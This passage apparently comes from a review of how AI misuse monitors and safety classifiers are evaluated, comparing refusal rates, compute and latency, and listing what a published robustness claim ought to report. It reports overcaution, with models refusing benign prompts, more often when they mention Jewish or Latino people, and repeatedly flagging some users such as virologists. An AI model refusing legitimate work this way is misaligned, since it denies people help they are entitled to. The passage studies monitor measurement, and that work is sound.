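A monitor can always catch more by flagging more, so a robustness result should be reported with the same system's refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first constitutional classifiers, a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction is about a third against Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of that design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The earlier cascade had a lower rate than the new system, at 0.036%.

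These rates come from different periods and, in part, different Claude models, so small differences between them may not mean much. The reduction in computing also depends on the baseline. The new system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and still about 29 times less than the rebuilt older design.

The paper gives no figures for delay. An average wouldn't be enough, because in a cascade only some users wait. If a second stage adds half a second to 5.5% of requests, the average delay is under 0.03 seconds, but one request in 18 takes noticeably longer. If people review the uncertain cases, the number left for them also matters. Mazzoni and Failla therefore report what share of decisions have a confidence of at least 0.8 and how accurate those decisions are.

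False alarms aren't spread evenly across users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 queries a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days if flags were random. In practice, a virologist may get several a day and most people none, as the complaints about Claude Fable 5 showed.

The subject of a benign question can affect how often it is refused as much as the user's profession can. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Llama is a language model rather than a separate monitor, but a classifier that has learnt to associate certain groups with hate speech could make the same mistake. If few users mention those groups, these errors would barely change the overall false positive rate.

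A high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. Across the 21 models, the rates of refusing benign prompts and of harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

### What to demand of a published claim

A reader who meets a claim such as "our monitor catches 95% of misuse" should ask for the following:

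- Recall and the false positive rate at the same threshold, with the number of examples behind each. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several models had no false alarms on 125 benign prompts, and rightly adds that the true rate could be as high as 2.9%.
- A threshold that the researchers fixed on separate data. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, doing this lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average for one model. Other settings need the same care: Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining a probe with a guard on the same attacks they used to compare the combinations, although equal weights did almost as well.
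- Precision at several plausible base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for detectors of AI-driven deception. The FPR behind these figures should come from traffic like the product's own, because deliberately difficult benign cases would make precision look too low.
- The worst results by language, topic and length, for benign exchanges as well as harmful ones.
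- An account of who or what labelled the data, and how much the results change with a different judge.
- A baseline that the researchers tested themselves, under the same rules and on the same kind of traffic.
- Error rates at the old threshold after an update to the guarded model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures these separately from AUROC and counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half.
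- The computing cost, the delay for the slowest requests, and the share of legitimate users who get flagged repeatedly.
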